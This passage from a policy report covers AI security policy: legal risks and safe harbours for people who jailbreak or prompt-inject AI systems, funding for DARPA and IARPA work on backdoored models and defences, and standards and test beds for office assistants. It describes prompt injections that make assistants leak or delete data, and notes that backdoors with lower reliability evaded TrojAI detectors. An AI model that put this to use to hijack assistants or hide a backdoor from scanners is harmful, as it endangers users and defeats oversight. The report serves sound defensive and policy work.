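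CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA runs ANCHOR-CI and wrote the playbook, so the task force could easily end up asking companies for the same information that CISA does. Adding CISA to the task force would be a simple remedy, although Daniel told Axios in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on AI threats as it normally would.

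### Whether sharing warnings reduces harm

There is little evidence that ISACs reduce harm. IT-ISAC says they have proved their worth, but offers no measurements. Biometric Update quotes GAO's finding that the policies and actions under the 2015 Act "positively contributed to the sharing of cyber threat information". More sharing doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks, because companies can receive warnings without acting on them.

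The effect of sharing warnings is hard to measure. Companies that join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) probably take security more seriously than those that don't, so they might suffer fewer attacks anyway. They may also hear the same warnings from their software suppliers. If a warning does prevent an attack, the company may never know that it would have been attacked.

A new programme for AI warnings could collect better evidence from the start. Staff could record when a company noticed an attack, when the warning went out, which members changed their settings and which were later harmed by the same method. For less serious threats, they could send the warning to a random half of the members a few days early and compare the results. DHS could make this record-keeping a condition of funding for an AI-ISAC or an existing centre that takes on the work.

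## Should the law protect people who test AI systems without permission?

A company that runs a disclosure programme gives outsiders limited permission to look for flaws. But more than a third of AI vendors have no established disclosure policy, and several of the largest exclude jailbreaks from theirs. A researcher who tests those systems without permission may break a contract, and sometimes the law. Someone who only types prompts into a public chatbot runs little legal risk, and the most likely penalty is a closed account. The legal risk grows quickly once a test reaches other people's data or changes something in a connected service.

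### What a tester risks

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to get information from a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has, and to damage a computer by sending it code or commands. Companies can also sue under the CFAA, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Musser and colleagues point out that many of the law's provisions depend on unauthorised access, which an attack on an AI model may not need. For example, someone can attack a chatbot by typing into it, which its maker invites the public to do.

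The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use, and the Court held that this didn't violate the CFAA. By the same reasoning, a customer who uses an ordinary account to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has probably not exceeded authorised access. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a system off limits without any technical barrier.

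The provision on damage poses a greater legal risk to AI testers. The law defines damage broadly, as Musser and colleagues note. Corrupting stored data or knocking a program offline would count, and a tester can do either without breaking in first. Deliberately making an AI office assistant delete a colleague's files also counts. Feeding misleading examples to a model that learns from its users might count too, because the model could then behave differently for everyone. A jailbreak that changes one reply in the tester's own session hardly fits the definition.

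Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on software. Since 2015 an exemption has covered good-faith security research. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* argues that the exemption may not help people who test AI for safety, accuracy or discrimination. HackerOne runs bug bounties, so it gains when more testing is legal.

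For most testers, the more likely problem is breaking the company's terms of service. A company could sue over a breach, but it would have to prove its losses, and closing the tester's account is cheaper. The table is a rough interpretation of US law, which courts have hardly begun to apply to AI.

| What the tester does | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract and account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types jailbreaks into a public chatbot from an ordinary account | Low risk | Low risk | Often a breach, and the company may close the account |
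| Gets a model to reveal other people's data | Uncertain, and higher if the data sat behind a barrier | Usually low | Probably a breach, and privacy law may apply |
| Makes an assistant change or delete something in a connected service | High | Usually low | Probably a breach, possibly of two companies' terms |
| Breaks encryption to copy a model or its software | High on someone else's computer | High, unless the security exemption applies | Probably a breach |

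Testers can often avoid the more dangerous kinds of test. To test an office assistant, a researcher can open an account, fill it with invented documents and send a hostile email to it. This demonstrates the same flaw as an attack on a stranger's mailbox, but without a victim. Outsiders can't test every system this way, because they can't, for example, fill a bank's customer records with invented people.

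### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners doesn't qualify.

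The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A company can still sue, a state can still prosecute under its own law, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. It also covers only testing for security flaws. Testing for prompt injections that leak documents clearly qualifies, but testing for jailbreaks that produce dangerous advice may not, and testing whether a hiring model discriminates by race probably doesn't.

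Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reports that the department has since worked on revising its framework to encourage independent research on safety as well as security. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker. It is unclear whether the department finished the revision. The framework advises organisations on how to invite testers, so it would do little to protect someone testing the systems of a company that ignores it.

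Executive Order 14409 has added some uncertainty for researchers, because it tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases of AI-enabled unauthorised access. The order is aimed at criminals, but researchers now use AI agents to look for flaws too. The Justice Department could reassure them by stating that using an agent doesn't by itself make research bad-faith.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

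Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. One petition in the round that began in 2023 asked for permission to study bias in generative AI models and to share the methods and findings, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The request later grew to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI more generally. The witness list in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) includes HackerOne, the AI researcher Shayne Longpre, and representatives of copyright owners and of groups that license copy protection for video discs.

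The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Petitioners must show that the ban on bypassing access controls causes the harm they complain of (U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024)). An official explained that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problems, which lay outside section 1201, and that Congress or other agencies might act instead (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). This reasoning seems sound when the problem is a closed account, because an exemption from copyright law wouldn't reopen it.

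The Office did clarify that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* described as good news. For someone who only types prompts, this may be almost as useful as an exemption. But the clarification isn't a court ruling, and Alger cautioned that other research techniques could still violate section 1201.

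The next round opened in June 2026 and will set the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will review from scratch. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewals, so that protection will probably continue. The Office has grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The overview in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) doesn't say whether any of them concerns AI. Supporters' evidence was due on 7 December 2026, and the last comments are due in March 2027. A new AI petition would have to overcome the 2024 objection, for instance by naming a research technique that does require breaking an access control.

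### Britain's proposed defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no specific defence for good-faith researchers. RUSI, a security think tank, describes several failed attempts to add one. In 2023 a government review led by Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence. But in January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, rejected amendments that would have created one, warning that they could "inadvertently create a loophole". In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported.

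The details that emerged in May 2026 disappointed many researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing unnamed people briefed by officials, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. It would protect only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, who would have to do the tests personally. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the industry.

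The figure of 300 is a little misleading. More people could get accredited, and many of the 70,000 presumably never probe anyone else's systems, but that total also leaves out hobbyists and many academics who report flaws. The limit to scanning matters more, because it means the plan would do almost nothing for people who test AI models, even if all 70,000 qualified. Typing prompts into a chatbot isn't scanning, and a tester who had to stop at the first success couldn't measure how often a jailbreak works.

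The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. The government promised a defence in its National Cyber Action Plan of 9 December 2026 but didn't say who would qualify, and it hasn't yet published the bill that would create the defence (KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026)).

### Safe harbours from companies

AI developers can remove some of the risk to researchers without waiting for a new law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks them for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure practice. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a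 transparent way to appeal.

Longpre and colleagues treated account closures as seriously as lawsuits in their proposal, and the Copyright Office's decision later suggested that they were right to do so. They also thought that developers' own researcher access programmes were no substitute for the proposal, because a company that chooses its testers can leave out its critics.

Companies have made more progress on the legal promise. HackerOne now offers customers a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which extends its standard protections to AI testing, according to *Policy Pulse*. Under the standard protections, a company treats good-faith research as authorised, waives any terms of service that conflict with it, and promises not to sue. Treating the research as authorised also weakens a CFAA case, since much of that law depends on authorisation.

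A company can make these promises only for its own systems. If a tester's prompt injection makes a vendor's assistant change files that a customer keeps with a different company, neither the customer nor that company is bound by the vendor's promises. The promises also protect researchers' accounts less than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Waiving a term removes one reason for closing an account, but gives the researcher no way to get a closed account back.

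Researchers can get permission to test for the most serious harms through Anthropic's programme for biological jailbreaks or OpenAI's private campaigns, but they must sign non-disclosure agreements and give up the freedom to publish.

### Whether protection would help more than it harms

Supporters of legal protection expect it to lead to more testing and earlier reports. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has said that the Computer Misuse Act has a "chilling effect" on legitimate research. Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. None of this shows how many flaws go unreported, and people campaigning to change the law have reason to emphasize its harms.

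Opponents worry that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. British industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have less restrictive laws and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals. The lack of reports is weak evidence, but the worry also seems overstated because defendants would have to prove in court that the defence applies to them. An attacker who sold stolen records, or never told the vendor about the flaw, would struggle to do that.

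The worry is more serious for a promise to keep accounts open. A developer sees only prompts, and a researcher's request for help with a nerve agent can look identical to a criminal's. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts for such requests, 20 of them belonging to researchers, and everyone appeals. If reviewers clear 90% of the researchers and wrongly clear 5% of everybody else, they reopen 18 researchers' accounts and 49 others, so nearly three-quarters of the reopened accounts belong to people who aren't researchers. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise whenever researchers are a small minority. Having a university vouch for researchers before they start testing would avoid much of this problem.

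Testing also burdens services. A thorough test can take thousands of automated queries, and a promise of protection could bring in more of the careless reports that already overload bug bounty programs. Services can manage the queries by limiting their rate. Protection could also be limited to testers who report the model version, the prompts and the success rate, which would discourage some of the careless reporters.

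The danger to users' data is harder to manage. A researcher who proves that a model leaks personal information ends up holding some of it. The British plan would make researchers stop at once, but The Record's sources said that system owners routinely want proof before they act. A rule for AI could let testers repeat an attack as often as they needed on their own accounts with invented data. If real people's data appeared, they would have to stop, keep only what they needed to show the flaw, and delete it once the vendor had confirmed the report.

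### Judging conduct or checking credentials

A law can protect testers based on what they do or who they are. The Justice Department's policy is based on conduct, and so is the test favoured by CyberUp, a British campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act. Under that test, courts would weigh the likely harm against the benefit, and consider whether the action was proportionate as well as the tester's intent and competence. The British government's plan would also require testers to have a credential.

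Suppose a student attacks an AI assistant from a personal account full of invented documents and reports the flaw privately. Legal tests based on conduct would probably protect the student, but the British plan wouldn't. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that rules based on credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The advantage of credentials is that people know in advance whether they have them. A court applies a conduct test afterwards, when the researcher may already have paid for a lawyer. Researchers told The Record that a police officer had said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. They replied that nobody can get insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis. The Justice Department's policy is firmer than one officer's assurance, but it too depends on prosecutors' judgement. Written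 examples, such as a list of what a tester may do with an assistant that can send email, would make a conduct test more predictable.

The law should therefore rely mainly on conduct, because so many useful reports come from people without credentials. Credentials or a university's endorsement make more sense for privileges that a company has to grant in advance, such as an account that won't be closed when a researcher tests whether a model gives weapons advice. A law based on conduct also handles automated testing better. The British plan would require accredited people to do the testing themselves, and The Record found that it didn't address AI agents. A conduct-based law could hold the person who runs an agent responsible for what it accesses and does.

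### Whether AI needs its own anti-hacking law

Participants in the 2022 workshop advised against new laws to punish attacks on AI. They accepted that the CFAA might not cover some of these attacks, but they expected a law against "AI hacking" to be too broad, as critics have long said the CFAA is. They also thought other laws probably already covered malicious attacks, and wanted to see how the courts would handle them.

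Their concern about an overly broad law has become more pressing. More than a billion people now use AI, and a ban on tricking a model could turn customers into offenders for rewording a question after a refusal. Existing law also covers more of the serious attacks than it did in 2022, when researchers mostly studied altered images and copied models, which often involve no break-in. The CFAA has always punished the kind of harm an attacker does by hijacking an agent to steal access keys or delete files.

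Waiting for the courts has worked less well. Musser and colleagues themselves noted that courts rarely decide cybersecurity cases on the merits, and researchers face legal uncertainty in the meantime. But Musser and colleagues were advising against new crimes, and their reasons don't count against a new defence. A defence could even reduce the overbreadth they worried about.

Congress could turn the Justice Department's policy into a legal defence that also covers lawsuits, claims under section 1201 and tests of AI safety. The defence should exclude anyone who deliberately alters a live service or keeps people's data. Companies can't provide this protection themselves, because no company can bind a prosecutor or the owner of another system. A defence still wouldn't stop a developer from closing a tester's account. Governments are large customers, so they could discourage this by buying AI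 services only from suppliers that offer testers a safe harbour and a way to appeal.

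## What should public research money pay for?

Even with legal permission to test an AI system, researchers need tools for testing it, and developers need defences to install once someone has found a flaw. Participants in the 2022 workshop wanted public money to pay for more work on both. Musser and colleagues recommended that government AI research programmes give security more weight, partly by funding open-source tools. One participant said that adding a model to a product "is two lines of code; adding defenses can take hundreds". Machine-learning libraries offered hundreds of model designs, but very few of the libraries had much support for common defences.

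Musser and colleagues also worried that researchers were studying unlikely attacks. Some papers assumed that an attacker could alter individual pixels in an image, which someone trying to fool a street camera usually can't do. More money for the same kind of paper would have done little to help companies that use AI.

Four US programmes have funded different kinds of work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for open-source defence tools (GARD), attacks on military AI in the field (SABER) and a prize contest (the AI Cyber Challenge). IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, paid for research on hidden backdoors (TrojAI). The AI Cyber Challenge was for using AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software, while the other three deal with weaknesses in AI systems. Their costs are hard to compare because the available figures are a one-year budget request for GARD, two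 contracts for SABER and the prize fund for the AI Cyber Challenge.

### Open-source defence tools

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) looked for defences against broad classes of attack, and for better ways to test those defences. Most defences at the time worked only against the specific attack they were designed to stop. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the DARPA official Matt Turek gave an example of such deception, a sticker that makes a recognition system mistake a tank for a school bus.

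DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that other researchers can use. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a code library for attacking and defending models. Armory is a testbed that runs the same attacks on different defences and lets researchers vary the conditions. APRICOT is a set of images for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors. Google Research contributed "test dummies", simple versions of common defences that researchers can practise breaking. With these tools, researchers can test a new defence against known attacks without writing each attack from scratch. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, argued in a statement from DARPA (2021) that people often trust a system because a skilled evaluator has tested it with the right tools and data.

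The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for the rest of the military. Outside government, the toolbox has the best chance of lasting because its upkeep never depended on DARPA alone. IBM released it in 2018, before GARD paid to extend it, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

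There is less evidence that GARD's defences work. Turek called them state of the art, but he was describing his own agency's programme, and even the best available defences may be weak. GARD also focused largely on deceptive images and sensor data, and it wound down just as companies were connecting language models to email and files.

The vendor of an office assistant needs different tools, such as ready-made code that restricts the assistant while it reads a stranger's message, and tests of whether the restriction holds. Vendors have good reason to build these for their own products but less reason to make them work with competitors' models, so public money could usefully pay for shared versions.

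### Research on hidden backdoors

TrojAI, which began in 2020, looked for backdoors in already trained models. This matters to any organisation that downloads a model and can't see how it was trained. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

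The programme's testers trained clean and poisoned models. Research teams then submitted software to detect backdoors, and the testers ran it on models the teams had never seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main methods of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power.

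Some detectors that did very well in one test did badly when the testers changed the backdoors. In a round on language models, the testers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams separated the clean models from the poisoned ones perfectly. The testers later tried the same detectors on a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their results varied widely, and the worst detectors did little better than guessing.

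Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors from an earlier round, which covered question answering, lost little accuracy in a similar test. But the result suggests that an attacker might escape detection by settling for a backdoor that works less often.

The testers also trained simple classifiers to detect an active backdoor from a language model's internal activity. These were usually very accurate, but the testers had trained them on examples containing the trigger. Such classifiers can help researchers study a backdoor they already know about, but they wouldn't help a company that has downloaded a suspicious model and doesn't know what the trigger might be.

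Clean models also set off false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and detectors can flag this shortcut as a deliberate backdoor. Even after finding a backdoor, the teams couldn't guarantee that they had completely removed it. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had made the traditional detection methods obsolete. TrojAI didn't evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

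These results are disappointing, but they are useful to anyone thinking of buying a backdoor scanner. A buyer now knows to ask which kinds of backdoor the seller tested it on, and whether anyone has tested it on models from outside the seller's collection.

The programme's influence on other researchers is harder to judge. In AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, its manager said that TrojAI was affecting related science before it had finished. Reese and colleagues were more modest. They had hoped to involve the research community more, though they said that researchers around the world had used the datasets. IARPA still links to the datasets, documentation and leaderboard, so other teams can build on the work.

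### Attacks on military AI in the field

Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the risks to AI systems on a battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in exercises. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years, with four months of preparation, nine months of tests on ground vehicles, a similar stage for drones, and a final stage to write up the methods.

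Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An attacker can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. Bastian thought companies were testing language models and neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used in military vehicles. If so, industry is unlikely to do this research without public money. SABER also partly addresses Musser and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attacks.

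It is too early to say what SABER has achieved. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million.

Civilians may benefit little from the findings, because the military has good reason to keep weaknesses in its vehicles secret. The methods could be more widely useful. DARPA wants SABER to establish a red-teaming process that the Pentagon can keep using. A public version of that process could help a city test delivery robots without revealing how to stop a particular army truck.

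### Prizes for repairing ordinary software

In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems that searched real open-source projects for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could check the results. DARPA (2024) put the total prize fund at $29.5 million, and finalists could compete and accept prizes only if they agreed to release their systems.

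DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the competing systems improved greatly between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final a year later.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws, but later corrected the number to 63. The systems patched 68% of the 63 and 80% of the ones they found.

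DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of a repair. The seven finalists also searched the same code, so several of them could succeed on the same flaw. Together they spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final and found 72 different flaws, counting both planted and real ones. That is about $5,000 per flaw, not including salaries or prizes. Some companies pay outsiders more than that for reporting a single serious flaw.

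*SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, identifies technical advances by the teams and unresolved limitations. Some of those limitations appeared in later work on real software. The teams had to change their systems to produce reports that people could easily read, because the contest had only required data for a scoring program.

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of that money, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Trail of Bits, which came second, has also worked with the US health department to fix flaws in medical devices. But operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators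 thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

This contest has the best record of practical use among the four programmes, but paying for the same contest again would be hard to justify. AI companies now spend heavily on finding flaws in ordinary software, and maintainers can't keep up with the reports. A new contest could instead pay teams only when a maintainer accepts their patch, which would reward careful repairs and clear explanations.

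A contest is also easier to run when the judges can check the answers. They can test whether a patch blocks a planted flaw and whether the software still works. A defence against prompt injection is much harder to score, because if no one breaks it, that only shows that the attackers who took part couldn't do so in the time they had.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Sceptics of robustness research can point to many failed defences. The Pentagon, in budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, called existing defences "brittle" and blamed weak testing and a focus on individual attacks. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences against deceptive inputs in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Carlini and another group broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with attack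 success rates above 90%.

In both papers, the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as a determined attacker would. People who invent a defence often test it against existing attacks, and they have little reason to look for a new one that would ruin their own paper. Given this record, a government that only funds more defences should expect many of them to fail soon after publication.

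The usual answer is that governments should spend more on independent evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that each new defence costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of withstanding a determined attacker. A government that spent $10 million on ten defences could expect one to hold, on average. But users who couldn't tell which one it was would have only a 10% chance of choosing it.

If the government spent $8 million on eight defences, each with an independent 10% chance of holding, and $2 million on evaluators who tried to break them, the chance that at least one held would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Users would also know which one to choose. The real benefit would be smaller, because evaluators would miss some attacks, but it could still be large.

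Companies are unlikely to pay for enough testing of defences. A vendor gains little by proving that its own defence fails, and published results, like shared records of flaws, are public goods. Public funders can hire evaluators who have no stake in the defence and let them publish what they find. Funders should also give evaluators full details of how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once those details leak.

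Even independent evaluators need money to keep changing their tests. TrojAI had independent testers and hidden models, but four detectors still got perfect scores before the testers tried less reliable backdoors. Tools such as Armory also need money for updates, because they will give developers false confidence if nobody adds new attacks.

Evaluation also can't produce a defence, so some money has to go to people with new ideas. The failures reported in the two papers cast more doubt on defences that try to make a model recognise or refuse malicious text than on limits that ordinary code enforces outside the model, so new ideas for such limits may be the better investment.

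### Where new money is going

In June 2026 DARPA (2026) set out plans for AI Forge, a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. AI Forge will give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models. It covers adversarial robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (limiting what a model can do even if it misbehaves). Access to these models could help with one of TrojAI's main gaps, because researchers can't show that a detector works on the largest models without access to them. NSF plans to revisit the research problems every six months, which should make researchers less likely to spend years on outdated attacks.

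*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, recommends new programmes at agencies such as DARPA and IARPA. It proposes recruiting three managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems. The work on subverted models would be the most direct successor to TrojAI.

The White House may find some money in existing grants. Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, required the budget office to check whether any federal grant programme had funds for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The deadline was 2 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The phrase could cover either AI that finds flaws or methods of finding flaws in AI. Officials may well take it to mean AI that finds flaws in ordinary software, because the neighbouring clause on the clearinghouse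 concerns software vulnerabilities. The budget office could remove the doubt by inviting applications for both. The order requires a search for funds but doesn't require anyone to award a grant.

The president's 2027 budget request would increase spending on AI research but cut NIST's budget and reduce CISA's by about $707 million, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). GovExec expected Congress to change the plan significantly. The cuts could make the research less useful, because NIST staff helped test TrojAI's detectors and CISA sponsors the coordinators who pass warnings to companies. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon wants nearly $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities, up from about $15.1 billion in 2026. That total includes general cybersecurity and military cyber operations, so it doesn't show how much would be spent on AI security.

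European governments fund this work too. In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. In 2022 the EU began funding a research network called the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. Small grants like the British ones work well for attempts to break existing defences, because a skilled team mainly needs time and access to the system. They are less suited to projects like TrojAI, which trained large numbers of poisoned models.

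Funders should also budget for maintaining tools after a project ends. They could hold back a tenth of each tool-building grant and release it over the following two or three years, as long as people are using the tool and its developers are still fixing faults and adding new attacks. If nobody is using it, the money could go to another project.

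## What can standards and government testing add?

Before a hospital connects an AI assistant to its email, it needs to know whether the vendor has good security habits and how the assistant behaves under attack. Standards help with the vendor's habits, but only testing can show how a particular assistant behaves. Government testers have found serious flaws in leading AI products, and developers have fixed them, once within a day. But this testing depends largely on companies agreeing to it, and the US government now keeps most of its own work secret.

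### What a standards body contributes

A standards body supplies shared terms, a list of controls (security measures) and a text that contracts and audits can cite. If the hospital's contract requires only that the assistant be "secure", the vendor can argue after an attack that it met that requirement. A contract that names prompt injection, as NIST defines it, and lists what the assistant may access gives an auditor specific points to check.

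NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides terms for describing attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. Attackers may aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or misuse it. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but it sets no requirements for anyone to comply with.

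Organisations can use NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, IR 8596, to plan their security work. The preliminary draft of December 2025 takes the security outcomes listed in the Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use, and adds advice on AI to each. A security manager could use it to check whether the company's inventory includes its AI models, or whether its incident plan covers poisoned data. Only part of the profile concerns AI vulnerabilities, and the rest covers using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

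NIST's control overlays are more specific. US agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay for an office assistant could turn the general rule that every account should have as little access as possible into a ban on searching company files while the assistant reads a stranger's email. Overlays could reach government systems without a new scheme because agencies already have to use the catalogue.

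### Reporting and fixing flaws under the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement, and several provisions deal with receiving reports of flaws and fixing them.

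| What the standard asks for | What the vendor of an office assistant might do |
|---|---|
| A clear, accessible and public disclosure policy | Explain where to report a prompt injection and what evidence to send |
| Tested plans for incidents and recovery | Practise cutting off the assistant's access to email |
| Security updates where possible, with notice to the organisations running the system | Release and announce new code that restricts the assistant |
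| Contingency plans for when no update is possible | Prepare settings that turn off the riskiest functions |
| New security tests after a major update (recommended, not required) | Rerun old attacks after changing the underlying model |

The provision on contingency plans suits AI especially well because it allows for flaws that will never be patched. The disclosure policy would also be a real change for the many AI vendors that don't have one.

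But a vendor can comply with the standard and still refuse the reports that matter most to outsiders, because its disclosure policy doesn't have to cover jailbreaks. The standard also sets no deadline for answering a report or fixing a flaw, and it doesn't require developers to warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. A government that uses the standard in its own contracts could add these requirements. Laws can also make a standard binding, which raises separate questions about cost and enforcement.

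### Why the 2022 workshop wanted test beds

Participants in the 2022 workshop welcomed government guidance but thought machine learning was too broad a field for standards to settle particular cases. Musser and colleagues pointed out that a developer won't find the answer to "How do I verify the security of this particular model?" in a general standard. An auditor can confirm that the hospital's vendor has a disclosure policy and tests its assistant, but the assistant may still reveal patient records when it reads a cleverly worded email.

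Musser and colleagues recommended that governments provide test beds or enable audits. They suggested choosing a few high-risk uses and building tools that vendors could use to probe their own models. Governments would also learn how vulnerable existing products were to known attacks, and whether the products were becoming more secure against them. They modeled the proposal on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test.

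NIST has run that test continuously since 2017 and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST their software as compiled programs, and NIST runs each one on large sets of photos that developers can't see, such as visa and police photos. NIST measures how often the software wrongly matches photos of two different people and how often it fails to match two photos of the same person, then publishes the results under the developer's name. Participation is voluntary, and developers can submit new versions.

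NIST's test of face recognition software has revealed problems that a check of company procedures would probably have missed. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Others showed much smaller differences, so a buyer could use the results to choose a better product.

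### What carries over to AI security

A test bed for office assistants could copy most of this design. NIST could create a fictional company with staff, emails and documents, connect each vendor's assistant to it, and send every assistant the same hidden set of hostile messages. It would then publish how often each assistant leaked a document or took an action that its user hadn't requested.

The main difference is that attackers adapt to the software and photographs don't. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of hijacking attacks on an AI agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which red teamers designed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. A test bed that used only the existing attacks would have made the agent look fairly safe.

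Attackers can also keep trying. If a hostile email has a 1% chance of working on an assistant and an attacker sends 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. A useful test should therefore report the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

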